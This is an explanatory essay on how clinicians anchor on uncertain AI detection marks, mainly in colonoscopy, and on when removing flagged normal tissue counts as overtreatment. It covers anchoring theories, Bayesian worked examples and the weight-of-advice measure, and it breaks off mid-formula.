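# Anchoring on uncertain AI advice in clinical procedures, and the treatment of normal tissue flagged as abnormal

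## What the clinician sees, and what counts as overtreatment

Anchoring is the tendency of a later judgement to stay too close to a first value or suggestion. In several branches of medicine, the suggestion now comes from software that marks part of an image as possibly abnormal, sometimes during the examination. The clinician has to decide what to do about the mark. Treating the marked tissue when it is healthy exposes the patient to risk without benefit.

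Colonoscopy is the clearest example. An endoscopist slowly withdraws a flexible camera from the far end of a patient's large bowel, watching the bowel wall on a monitor. The AI draws a coloured box around a fold of normal wall, and she has a few seconds to decide what to do. She can move on, or she can stop, wash the spot, add gas to flatten the fold and look again from closer up. She can also mistake the fold for a small flat polyp and cut it out, in which case a pathologist will later report normal bowel lining.

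Polyps are small growths on the lining of the colon, and most cause no symptoms. Neoplastic polyps, mainly adenomas, can become cancer, while non-neoplastic ones, such as most small hyperplastic polyps, are very unlikely to. In a polypectomy, the endoscopist removes a polyp with forceps or a wire loop passed through the endoscope. She usually does this in the same session, so that the patient doesn't have to repeat the diet, laxatives and sedation. Removal carries a higher risk of bleeding and perforation (a hole in the bowel wall) than colonoscopy alone, according to *Artificial intelligence software to help detect and characterise colorectal polyps* (2025), a set of committee papers from NICE, which appraises medical technologies for the health service in England.

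Endoscopists also miss polyps, which is why units buy the software. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* (Hsieh, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of trials in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 36.6% of patients with the software and 25.2% without it. Results from ordinary practice are weaker. *Artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Olabintan, Fearnley and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of non-randomised studies that showed no significant gain. Endoscopists still have a decent reason to take the software's boxes seriously, which makes the false ones harder to deal with.

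### What appears on the screen

Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks places on the live image where a lesion may be. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) labels the lesion in view, for example as neoplastic or hyperplastic. Some products do both.

*A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* (Cherubini and Ngo Dinh, 2023), written by two employees of the manufacturer, describes in detail the workings of GI Genius, the first such device on the market. The endoscope delivers 50 to 60 images a second. The device sends one copy of the signal straight to the monitor and another to a neural network trained on colonoscopy frames in which specialists had drawn boxes around the polyps. The network takes about 10 milliseconds per image. If it finds something that resembles a polyp, a box appears on the next frame. The network searches every frame separately, so a slight change of angle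 or light can make a box vanish and come back.

Most false boxes appear only briefly, but boxes on real polyps can flicker too. In a test on 150 recorded colonoscopies, the second version of GI Genius produced about 106 false boxes per patient that lasted less than half a second, and fewer than two that lasted two seconds or more. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* summarises a frame-by-frame study by Brand and colleagues, in which the same product boxed all 118 polyps at some point, but in only 48% of the frames that showed one. When the researchers ignored every box that lasted three frames or fewer, they began to miss some polyps, especially flat ones. The box in the opening case, which settles on a fold and stays there, is of a rarer kind that is harder to deal with.

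The box also tends to appear before the endoscopist has formed a view. *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software* timed the software and the endoscopists from the first frame that showed a polyp. The median delay was 0.48 seconds for the software and 2.20 seconds for the endoscopists. Part of that gap is the time the endoscopists took to press a key, but the software would probably still have been faster without it.

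The box is uncertain advice mostly because it doesn't show whether a detection is strong or weak. The software scores each region and draws a box whenever the score passes a cut-off. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists*, used a cut-off of 0.3, so a region that scores 0.31 gets the same box as one that scores 0.99. They point out that endoscopists working without the software, by contrast, recognise some polyps at a glance and only suspect others, which they move closer to check.

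Formally, a CADe box is a prompt to look. Olympus describes its ENDO-AID system as directing the user's attention to areas of interest for further assessment, and Pentax states that its Discovery system is not intended to recommend any diagnosis or treatment; NICE reproduces both statements. The endoscopist decides whether to cut and, as Olabintan and colleagues note, is accountable for that decision under current practice. Whether she treats the box as a prompt to look or as a sign that a polyp is there depends on her rather than the product.

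*Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* says that CADx plays a larger part in the decision than CADe does. On GI Genius, the CADx label appears when the endoscopist holds the camera steady on a lesion. One network classifies each frame as adenoma or non-adenoma, and another scores image quality so that blurred frames do not count. The display shows the majority answer over a moving window of recent frames, so the label can change while the endoscopist is looking at it. The four possible outputs are "adenoma", "non-adenoma", "no-prediction" and, while the device still needs more frames, "analyzing". "No-prediction" means that neither diagnosis had a majority, not that the tissue is harmless.

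Endoscopists use these signals to judge how confident the software is. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), 21 endoscopists watched 504 video clips of lesions, with and without the changing GI Genius label, and were asked what the software's opinion was and how confident it seemed. They took a steady label as a sign of confidence and frequent "no-prediction" outputs as a sign of doubt. They were broadly right, since the label was correct 91% of the time where they rated the software's confidence as very high and 67% where they rated it very low. But any two endoscopists agreed on the software's opinion in only 77% of clips on average. Agreement rises to 94% when clips that someone read as "uncertain" are excluded, so they disagreed mainly over when a wavering label amounts to no advice.

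### Normal lining, harmless polyps and samples that missed

Overtreatment here means removing, biopsying or otherwise treating tissue when the patient had nothing to gain from it. It is hard to count from pathology reports because "not disease" covers three different situations, which studies often group together.

In the literature that Hsieh and colleagues reviewed, the artefacts and normal lining that most often trigger false marks are crumpled folds, faeces, debris and bubbles. They also list the ileocaecal valve (the normal junction with the small bowel), suction marks and the occasional round drug capsule. Campion, O'Connor and Lahiff (2024), in *Human-artificial intelligence interaction in gastrointestinal endoscopy*, add diverticula, small pouches in the bowel wall. The proportions vary a good deal between studies. Anderloni, Craviotto and Lamonaca (2020), in *Computer-aided detection-assisted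 colonoscopy*, traced 88% of false marks to the bowel wall and 12% to its contents. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Detection of Colon Polyps* attributed 29 of 52 false alarms to faeces and 10 to folds. The first paper reports about 27 false marks per examination and the second 0.35, so they almost certainly counted different things.

Folds in the bowel wall matter because an endoscopist can cut one. Lei and colleagues photographed polyp-free stretches of bowel twice, once fully inflated and once after letting gas out so that the wall wrinkled. Their software wrongly marked about 4% of the inflated images and about 22% of the deflated ones. Seven experienced endoscopists, viewing the same still images without help, wrongly suspected a polyp in about 13% and 16%, respectively. So software repeats an old human error when it mistakes a fold for a polyp, and adding gas is a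 sensible thing to try before using the forceps. However, still images are easier to control than a moving bowel, and the study tested only one system at one hospital.

A false alarm on a bubble wastes only time, because there is nothing to remove. Removing a normal fold is overtreatment, whatever its location or size. Some false alarms for polyps, however, mark tissue that is abnormal in another way. The 52 false alarms above included four ulcers and four submucosal tumours (growths beneath the lining), which may well need a different kind of attention.

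Harmless polyps are different because there is a real growth in view. *Comparison of the Ability of Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Systems and Endoscopists* counts marks on non-neoplastic lesions, such as hyperplastic polyps, separately from marks where there is no lesion, and more studies should do the same. Whether removing a hyperplastic polyp is overtreatment depends on its size and location. The European endoscopy society's 2024 guideline, as NICE reports it, recommends removing every polyp except those of 5 mm or less in the rectum or neighbouring sigmoid colon that the endoscopist predicts with high confidence to be non-adenomatous. Such small hyperplastic polyps have a negligible risk of progressing there, so the endoscopist can leave them. Removal is easier to justify elsewhere in the colon, because hyperplastic polyps belong to the serrated family,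 named for its saw-toothed look under the microscope, and some colorectal cancers develop from serrated growths. Hsieh and colleagues therefore consider removal justified for all hyperplastic polyps except the tiny ones at the lower end of the bowel.

A 4 mm hyperplastic polyp in the rectum and an identical one in the ascending colon can get the same pathology report, but only the first removal counts as overtreatment. A figure such as the 39% increase in hyperplastic polyp removals that *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* discusses therefore can't be read as a 39% increase in needless treatment. The machine's label is also not enough to determine whether a removal is needless. The version of GI Genius that Cherubini and Ngo Dinh describe classes sessile serrated lesions as "non-adenoma" along with hyperplastic polyps, although sessile serrated lesions are more likely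 to turn into cancer if left in place. These lesions are rare among tiny polyps of the rectum and sigmoid, where the leave-it rule applies, but an endoscopist who relied on the label to leave a polyp further up the colon would be making a mistake.

The European exception requires high confidence, so when the screen shows "no-prediction" and the endoscopist is unsure herself, under the guideline she should remove the polyp. If it turns out to be hyperplastic, the patient gained nothing, even though the endoscopist followed the guideline. Overtreatment in this sense is judged from the later pathology result. Whether the decision was poor depends on what she could see and know at the time.

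A pathology report can also read "normal" when the patient had a real polyp. An endoscopist might see a 3 mm polyp but close the forceps slightly to one side and remove normal lining. Or she might remove the polyp, but the thin slices that the laboratory cuts from the specimen don't pass through it. Neither case is overtreatment, because the patient stood to benefit from the removal, and if the polyp is still in the bowel, the patient was undertreated. Hsieh and colleagues note that some studies count a false positive whenever an endoscopist removes tissue after the AI marks it and a pathologist finds it normal. That count will include some of these missed polyps as well as normal folds.

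### Anchoring, its neighbours, and caution

Suppose the endoscopist looks closely at the fold and sees smooth, regular lining. She would have called it normal without the box, but with the box she concludes that it is "probably a polyp". She has moved away from the suggestion, but less far than the view warranted, and that shortfall is anchoring. Campion and colleagues likewise describe anchoring as people adjusting too little from outside advice towards their own opinion.

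Automation bias is the wider tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself; an endoscopist with this bias would skip the close look. (Reverberi and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for uncritical acceptance of false alarms, and call uncritical acceptance of false reassurance "automation complacency".) Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and favour evidence that fits what one already believes, as when she notices the one reddish patch on the fold and passes over its regular surface. Alert fatigue is a weakened response to alarms after many of them, which makes her more likely to ignore the box even when it marks a real polyp.

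Caution is harder to separate from anchoring than any of these. An endoscopist may conclude, after a proper look, that the fold is very probably normal, and remove it anyway because she thinks a missed cancer is far worse than a needless removal. She is acting on a small probability that the box has not distorted. Many good endoscopists work this way, and Lei and colleagues defend the principle "better to suspect than to miss" for the detection stage, though suspecting a fold is different from removing it. The specimen and the pathology report are the same whether anchoring or caution led to the removal.

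The same ambiguity appears in experiments. Reverberi and colleagues found that expert endoscopists accepted wrong "adenoma" labels more often than non-experts did. The researchers interpreted this as clinical prudence, which may be right, but the experts could also have given the same answers because the label had changed what they believed.

### The same decision outside the bowel

Similar situations arise wherever software marks tissue and a clinician acts on the mark, but the possible harm and the time available to decide differ. An endoscopist checking the gullet for early cancer may take an extra biopsy at a marked spot, which is a smaller intervention than removing a polyp, though she decides just as quickly. Clinicians can study a retinal photograph for as long as they want, and a false mark normally leads to a referral and a second examination before anyone treats the eye. The tissue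 on a pathology slide has already left the body, but a false mark on benign cells could contribute to a cancer diagnosis, and so to an operation. Campion and colleagues also cite studies of mammography and histology in which clinicians made the opposite error, relying too heavily on wrong advice that called cancers benign.

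## How a suggestion shifts a judgement, and when following it is reasonable

An endoscopist who looks at a fold the AI has marked and concludes that it is "probably a polyp" may have given the mark too much weight or the right amount. Deciding which requires knowing how suggestions shift judgement and how far they should. Psychologists have several explanations of the shift, nearly all from experiments in which people estimate numbers. Probability theory provides the standard for how large the shift should be.

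### Adjusting from a starting point

In the best-known anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974) spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

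Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number, move away from it and stop too early. The starting point can also come from a person's own partial calculation. They gave two groups of students five seconds to estimate the same product, written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 for one group and in ascending order for the other. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, both far below the correct answer of 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated.

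Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, proposed that people adjust too little because they stop once they reach a plausible value, and go further only if they are able and willing to. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka might start from 0°C, know that this is too warm, and go down until the temperature seems about right. Because a range of temperatures seems about right, she stops at the end of the range nearest to 0°C. FORRT's replication record for the paper lists one failed attempt and one with mixed results.

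On this account, the endoscopist starts at "polyp" because of the box around the fold. She sees smooth lining, moves towards "normal", and stops at the first judgement she could defend. If the fold is plainly normal, she still ends at "normal", because "polyp" was never plausible. So the box should mislead her most when the tissue is ambiguous, and more so when she is hurried or distracted.

One difficulty is that the AI supplies the box, not the endoscopist. In an earlier paper, *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich concluded that people adjust from values they generate themselves and know to be wrong, but not from uncertain values that someone else supplies. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010), Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson argued that people adjust from supplied values too, but that the adjustment is hard to detect when people don't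 know which direction to adjust in. An endoscopist should rarely have that problem, because a judgement that starts at "polyp" can only move towards "normal". If Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson are right, extra effort should help her.

### Looking for a polyp and finding one

Mussweiler, Englich and Strack's textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* raises a more basic objection to insufficient adjustment as an explanation. Insufficient adjustment can explain why estimates shift toward a value that people reject, such as 0°C for the freezing point of vodka. But people have no reason to start adjusting from a value they find plausible, and plausible values also shift estimates. An AI's box on an ambiguous fold is a plausible suggestion.

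Selective accessibility is an alternative explanation of anchoring. To compare a quantity with an anchor, people test whether the two might be equal by recalling knowledge that fits. For example, someone asked whether African countries make up more or less than 65% of UN members thinks that Africa is a huge continent, or that it has more countries than she can remember. Those thoughts come to mind when she then makes her own estimate, so the estimate ends up too high.

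In one experiment by Mussweiler and Strack, participants compared the average price of a German car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, then told real words from non-words as fast as they could. They were quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW" after the high price, and words such as "VW" after the low one. The comparison had changed what they could easily think of, as it should if the theory is correct.

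An endoscopist who tests whether a marked fold could be a polyp will look for what a polyp would show, perhaps a slight redness or a raised edge. She then decides while thinking of the redness and not the regular surface. This can happen even if she is careful throughout. The theories have different practical implications here, because more thought can make selective recall worse. Mussweiler and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had more information about the target showed more anchoring. On this account, looking at the fold for longer helps only if she spends some of that time looking for signs of normal lining.

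Experience may not protect her much either. In a study that Mussweiler and colleagues describe, trial judges with an average of more than 15 years on the job read a rape case and a demand for a sentence of either 34 or 12 months. Those who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer, although the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. But some experiments have found that knowledgeable people anchor less or not at all.

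Applying all these experiments to endoscopy also requires an extrapolation, though it seems a reasonable one. Mussweiler and colleagues define anchoring as the assimilation of a *numeric* judgement to an earlier standard, and a coloured box contains no number. We therefore have to treat the endoscopist's sense of how likely a polyp is as the number that the box shifts.

### Stopping early because time is costly

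Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, accept that people stop adjusting their estimates early and ask whether they are wrong to. In their model, a person starts from an anchor and repeatedly considers a small change to her estimate. She is more likely to make the change if the new value is more probable than the old one. After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters. But each step takes time, so she chooses the number of steps that minimises the expected combined loss from time spent and error in the final estimate. That number is very small, so even someone who makes ideal use of limited time will give answers that lean towards the anchor.

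In this model, people stop adjusting after a number of steps that works well on average for that kind of task, whereas in Epley and Gilovich's account they stop when they reach a value that looks plausible. Two companion experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) supported the model's central prediction that people adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher and more when the penalty for errors is higher, whether or not they generated the anchor themselves.

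For colonoscopy, the model implies that the endoscopist gives a marked fold about as much scrutiny as marked folds usually deserve, and then acts. Missing a cancer seems far worse than cutting out a few millimetres of normal lining, so the model also suggests that she should move further from a false reassurance than from a false alarm.

However, a choice that is rational in this model could still be bad for the patient, because the model uses the decision-maker's own view of the drawbacks. The endoscopist saves time, while the patient bears the risk of bleeding.

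### What a box is worth

Bayes' rule, unlike these theories, specifies how far the box *should* shift her judgement. It multiplies the odds of neoplasm before the box appears by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the software is to mark neoplastic tissue than normal tissue.

In an invented case, an endoscopist has looked closely at a fold. Given what she saw and how rare neoplasms are at such spots, the chance that it is neoplastic is 2%. The software draws a box around 60% of neoplastic patches that look like this and 20% of normal ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Out of 5,000 such patches, 100 are neoplastic and 60 of those get a box. The other 4,900 are normal and 980 of them get a box. So 60 of the 1,040 boxed patches are neoplastic, or 5.8%. The box has tripled the odds, from 1:49 to 3:49.

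So the chance of neoplasm is nearly three times as high once the box appears, though about 94% of the boxes on patches like this one are still false alarms. The box gives the endoscopist useful information, but treating it as a diagnosis would be a serious mistake.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, modified Bayes' rule to describe people who weigh evidence badly:

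$$P(\tilde{Y} \mid D, f(M)) \;\propto\; P(D \mid \tilde{Y})^{\alpha} \; P(f(M) \mid \tilde{Y})^{\beta} \; P_{pr}(\tilde{Y})^{\gamma}$$

Here $\tilde{Y}$ is the person's answer (neoplastic or normal), $D$ is what she can see, $f(M)$ is the software's output, and $P_{pr}$ is what she believed before seeing either. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one works out the right-hand side for each possible answer and compares the results. If all three exponents equal 1, this is Bayes' rule, assuming that what she sees and the software's output are independent pieces of evidence (discussed below). An exponent above 1 gives a piece of evidence too much weight, and one between 0 and 1 gives it too little.

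Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring as β greater than 1, with correspondingly less weight on the person's own view and prior belief, and confirmation bias as γ greater than 1. They place selective accessibility in α because it distorts how a person reads what is in front of her. This fits slightly awkwardly with Mussweiler and Strack, who treat selective accessibility as the main mechanism of anchoring. A box could lead an endoscopist to overrate the box itself, which the formula represents in β, or to misread the fold, which it represents in α, even though she may make the same mistake either way.

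A second endoscopist sees the same fold and the same box but counts the box twice, as if two independent systems had marked the fold. Her β is 2, and the other exponents stay at 1. The likelihood ratio of 3 becomes 3², or 9, so the odds rise from 1:49 to 9:49, which is a chance of 15.5%.

The formula also assumes that the endoscopist's view and the software's output are independent once the true nature of the tissue is known. Colonoscopy probably violates this assumption, because a crumpled fold can cause both to err. If the same crease made her hesitate and triggered the box, the box is weaker evidence than a ratio of 3 suggests. In the extreme case, where the software has responded only to features she has already weighed, the correct ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 2%. She could then unintentionally count the same evidence twice by applying Bayes' rule as if the box were new evidence.

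### When removal is worthwhile

A probability doesn't settle whether to cut. That depends on what is at stake on each side.

Let *B* be the benefit of removing a neoplastic patch and *C* the cost of removing a normal one, both measured against leaving the tissue alone. If the chance of neoplasm is *p*, removal brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when the first exceeds the second, which works out as

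$$p > \frac{C}{C + B}$$

If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, the treatment threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The endoscopist who counts the box once puts the probability at 5.8% and leaves the fold, while the one who counts it twice puts it at 15.5% and removes it. When the pathologist reports normal lining, her colleague can fairly say that the box misled her.

Suppose a third endoscopist weighs the box correctly but thinks missing a neoplasm is worse than the others do. She judges the benefit of removing a neoplasm to be 19 times the harm of removing normal tissue, so her threshold is 5%. Her estimate of 5.8% is above that threshold, so she removes the fold, and her decision involves no bias.

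Checking whether the box changed the decision doesn't identify anchoring either, because the box can change an unbiased endoscopist's decision too. With the numbers above, she removes the marked fold if she puts the benefit at more than about 16 times the harm, but removes the unmarked fold only if she puts it at more than 49 times. If her estimate falls between those thresholds, she will remove the fold when there is a box and leave it when there isn't.

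Caution and anchoring produce different patterns of judgement across several patches of tissue. The table adds two patches to the original fold. One is a marked patch that looks even more normal than the fold, with a 1.5% chance of neoplasm before taking the box into account. The other is a more suspicious patch, at 7%, which the endoscopist sees with the software switched off.

| Endoscopist | Marked, 2% before the box | Marked, 1.5% before the box | Software off, 7% |
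|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the box once, removes above 10% | 5.8%: leaves | 4.4%: leaves | leaves |
| Counts the box twice, removes above 10% | 15.5%: removes | 12.1%: removes | leaves |
| Counts the box once, removes above 5% | 5.8%: removes | 4.4%: leaves | removes |

A cautious endoscopist removes more doubtful tissue whether or not the software is running, while an anchored one is more aggressive than her colleagues only when a box appears. We can't tell them apart from a single removal, because it depends on two unknowns, the weight she gives the box and the threshold she applies. Rastogi and colleagues avoid this problem by having their decision-maker pick whichever answer is more probable. That rule is fine for their task, predicting whether students would pass a course, but it isn't a sensible way to handle a possible cancer.

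### Is following the advice anchoring at all?

In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Jason Collins (2025) thinks that much of what researchers call anchoring on AI is not anchoring. His example is a set of experiments by Rastogi and colleagues. In the first, crowd workers predicted students' results with the help of a model that the experimenters described as 85% accurate. The training examples were consistent with that figure. In the test, the researchers deliberately reversed some of the model's predictions, so that only 58% of the predictions shown were right. They then measured anchoring as agreement with the model on cases where participants knew enough to disagree.

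Collins objects that the participants were using the information they had. If someone believes that a model is 85% accurate, its prediction *should* change her judgement a lot, and she isn't irrational just because the experimenters had misled her.

A simple calculation supports his argument. Suppose a participant thinks, from her own reading, that the model's answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model is 85% accurate for both passes and fails, she should raise her estimate to about 71% and follow the model. The predictions she actually saw were less accurate, and at their accuracy she should raise it only to about 37% and keep her own judgement. Because she knows only the 85% figure, she is right to follow the model, though an observer who knows the lower accuracy would see blind reliance.

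Collins also points out that agreement is a crude measure. A participant who agrees may have started from the model's answer and adjusted too little, or she may defer to the model unless she sees a clear reason not to. An experiment that records only "agreed" or "disagreed" can't distinguish these processes.

Following advice is not in itself anchoring. The number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and any movement towards it was an error. A detection box does carry information, so some movement is correct, such as the rise from 2% to 5.8% in the worked example.

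However, this defence covers only the shift that the information justifies. The endoscopist who goes on to 15.5% has overshot, even though the box gave some useful information. House prices are a real example of an anchor that can both inform a judgement and bias it. In a study by Northcraft and Neale that Mussweiler and colleagues describe, estate agents received ten pages of facts about a house, with a listing price that the researchers had set above or below its appraised value. The agents' valuations followed the listing price. An asking price is normally some guide to a house's value, so part of that shift may have been reasonable. The experiment doesn't show how large a part, and studies of AI advice usually have the same limitation.

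Collins goes further and argues that people generally rely on algorithms too little. He cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two did alone. That finding supports him less than he suggests, because a team can fall short either when the person overrides good advice or when she accepts bad advice she would have rejected alone. His point is most convincing for statistical predictions, where algorithms tend to beat people. Detection software is built to mark anything that might be a polyp, and it may well be a worse guide to what to remove than the endoscopist's own judgement.

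The experiment he criticises also resembles a real hazard. Rastogi and colleagues defend the inflated accuracy figure by noting that a model can perform worse in use than in training. An endoscopist might likewise know her software only from trials on patients with better bowel preparation. If she believes that a box is nine times as likely to appear on neoplasm as on normal tissue, but the ratio in her unit is 3, she arrives at 15.5% without any bias, the same estimate as the colleague who counts the box twice. Telling her the local figures should correct her estimate but probably wouldn't correct the colleague's.

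### A triage note and a missed clot

One large study, which didn't involve AI, comes fairly close to isolating the effect of a suggestion on doctors' judgement. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill. Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit, and in about 4% of cases the nurse's note mentioned heart failure.

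Ly and colleagues found that physicians tested for a clot in 8.8% of visits when the note mentioned heart failure and in 13.4% when it did not, after adjusting for patients' characteristics and comparing visits to the same physician. When the note mentioned heart failure, physicians also tested about 15 minutes later, if they tested at all, ordered more of the blood tests that check for worsening heart failure, and diagnosed fewer clots in the emergency department (0.08% of visits against 0.23%).

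These differences seem unjustified, because patients whose note mentioned heart failure were apparently about as likely to have a clot as the others. Within 30 days, physicians had diagnosed a clot in 1.2% of them and 1.1% of the others. Much like the wheel of fortune, the note apparently carried little or no information about clots, yet it changed physicians' decisions. The 30-day figures are imprecise, and the data are compatible with a clot rate about a fifth lower in the group whose note mentioned heart failure. Even that would not fully account for the drop in testing, which was about a third.

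The study is observational, though, and nurses didn't mention heart failure at random. JournalFeed, a digest of medical research, notes that 43.6% of the patients whose note mentioned heart failure had a recent admission for it, against 25.5% of the others, and that the tests counted as a search for a clot have other uses. Ly and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may have seen signs that the records don't capture, such as swelling in both legs. They also say the suggestion may have come from the patient. Someone who tells the nurse "it's my heart again" will probably tell the doctor too. In that case a suggestion would still have swayed the physician, but the written note would not be the cause.

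This is the best field evidence here that an early label can sway physicians at work, but I would not conclude much more than that from it about colonoscopy.

The label led physicians to do less, whereas a false box around normal tissue can lead an endoscopist to do more. The physicians also had over an hour on average before ordering the test, while an endoscopist has only seconds to decide.

### What would show anchoring in the strict sense

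Strictly, an endoscopist is anchored if the box moves her belief further than its information justifies. Showing this requires an experiment in which both the researchers and the endoscopist know how informative the box is.

The cleanest test would adapt the wheel-of-fortune experiment to recorded clips of bowel wall. Researchers would place boxes on the clips at random, tell the endoscopists they had done so, and ask for the chance of neoplasm in each clip. Random boxes have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they give no reason to change an estimate. If the endoscopists still gave higher estimates for marked clips than for the same clips unmarked, the difference would be anchoring, because neither reasonable updating nor misinformation about the boxes could explain it.

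Asking for a probability separately from the decision to remove is just as important, because caution affects the decision but not the probability. It would also help answer Collins's question about deference, because endoscopists who adjust too little would probably give estimates between their unaided view and the software's, while those who defer would mostly repeat the software's verdict.

With genuine boxes, researchers would have to tell participants how often the software marks normal and neoplastic tissue of that kind, and compare their estimates with the Bayesian answer. The measure called weight of advice records how far people move towards the advice, but not how far they should have moved. Researchers could also vary whether the endoscopist sees the box before or after she studies the fold. Under Bayes' rule the order makes no difference, provided that she ends up with the same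 evidence. If her estimate is higher when the box comes first, the order has affected her judgement in a way that the evidence can't justify.

No study appears to have tested endoscopists on all of this. Nobody can place random boxes in live practice, so the nearest substitute is to compare, as in the table, whether an endoscopist who removes a lot of marked normal tissue is equally quick to remove doubtful tissue when the software is off.

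## Measuring how far clinicians follow wrong suggestions

Researchers have also run simpler experiments, which fall short of that strict test, on several groups of clinicians. These experiments measure how much clinicians change their judgement after seeing the software's advice, and whether they change it less when the advice is wrong.

### The basic test

The endoscopist first watches a clip of bowel wall without the software. She says whether she would remove anything or, better, how likely the tissue is to be neoplastic. She then sees the clip with the software's advice and answers again. The researchers compare both answers with a reference diagnosis, which for a polyp is normally the pathologist's report.

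Researchers can't tell whether the software's advice changed a clinician's answer unless they record her answer before she sees the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives another reason to record this first answer, which is that researchers can then compare her actual results with the best she could have achieved by combining her own judgement with the software's.

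The clips must also include enough cases in which the software is wrong. If it is right on 95 clips out of 100, only five can show whether a clinician follows wrong advice, and she would probably misjudge some of those even without it. Researchers therefore select cases on which real software failed, or make up wrong advice.

Either way, the software is wrong more often than it would be in clinical use, and participants may notice. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used an AI that was wrong on 9 of 21 X-ray examinations. Participants' trust in it fell by about 0.7 points on a 0-to-5 scale over the experiment. Other researchers build up trust first. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, showed radiologists five sample cases in which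 the AI was right, then a set in which half the cases contained a false mark. Collins's objection applies here, because radiologists who had seen only correct marks had some reason to expect more correct marks.

### One session or two rounds weeks apart

Rainey and colleagues collected answers before and after the AI's advice in one session. Their 94 participants, 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, first judged X-rays of the arm and hand without AI help. They answered again after seeing a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on, and a third time after seeing its verdict with a percentage confidence.

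In this design the clinician has no time to change in other ways, but she sees the image a second time and might have changed her answer even without advice. She also commits to an answer before seeing the advice, so she may anchor on her own judgement instead of the software's. In colonoscopy the software's box usually appears before the clinician has made a judgement, so a one-session experiment may understate the box's influence.

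The alternative is to leave several weeks between the rounds so that the clinician forgets the cases. The advice can then be on the screen from the start, as it is in practice. Kim and colleagues waited at least four weeks and told their radiologists to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

Two-round studies are hard to interpret because people can give different answers to the same case without any advice. When an endoscopist's first answer is "leave" and the software flags the tissue, any change of mind counts as following the software. If she would reverse 10% of such answers on a second viewing anyway, a switching rate of 10% doesn't show that the software influenced her. Numerical estimates have a similar problem. Someone whose first estimate was too low by chance will probably give a higher one next time, and if the advice is close to the truth, she will appear to have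 moved towards it.

Practice is another problem if everyone does the unaided round first. Kim and colleagues dealt with this by having each radiologist read half the cases with the AI in the first session and the other half with it in the second. They did not have a comparison group that did both rounds without advice. Such a group is a better safeguard against both problems because it shows how much answers change without advice.

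### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells. The AI estimates 60%, and she revises her estimate to 42%. She has moved 12 of the 30 points between the two estimates, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

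*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), which used this kind of task, cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. It also cites a study in which general practitioners moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk, and the view that 50% is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. That view can only be right if the adviser is about as accurate as the person, so moving 54% of the way is too far if the tool is poor and not far enough if it is excellent.

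The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because it divides by zero. It can also give values outside the range from 0 to 1. If the pathologist had ended at 66%, beyond the advice, her weight would be 1.2, and if she had gone down to 24%, it would be −0.2. The most extreme values occur when the first estimate is close to the advice. With a first estimate of 58% and advice of 60%, a final answer of 63% gives a weight of 2.5, although she moved only five points. Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect.

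They use a normalised version that always stays within the range:

$$\text{normalised weight} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{first}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{first}|}$$

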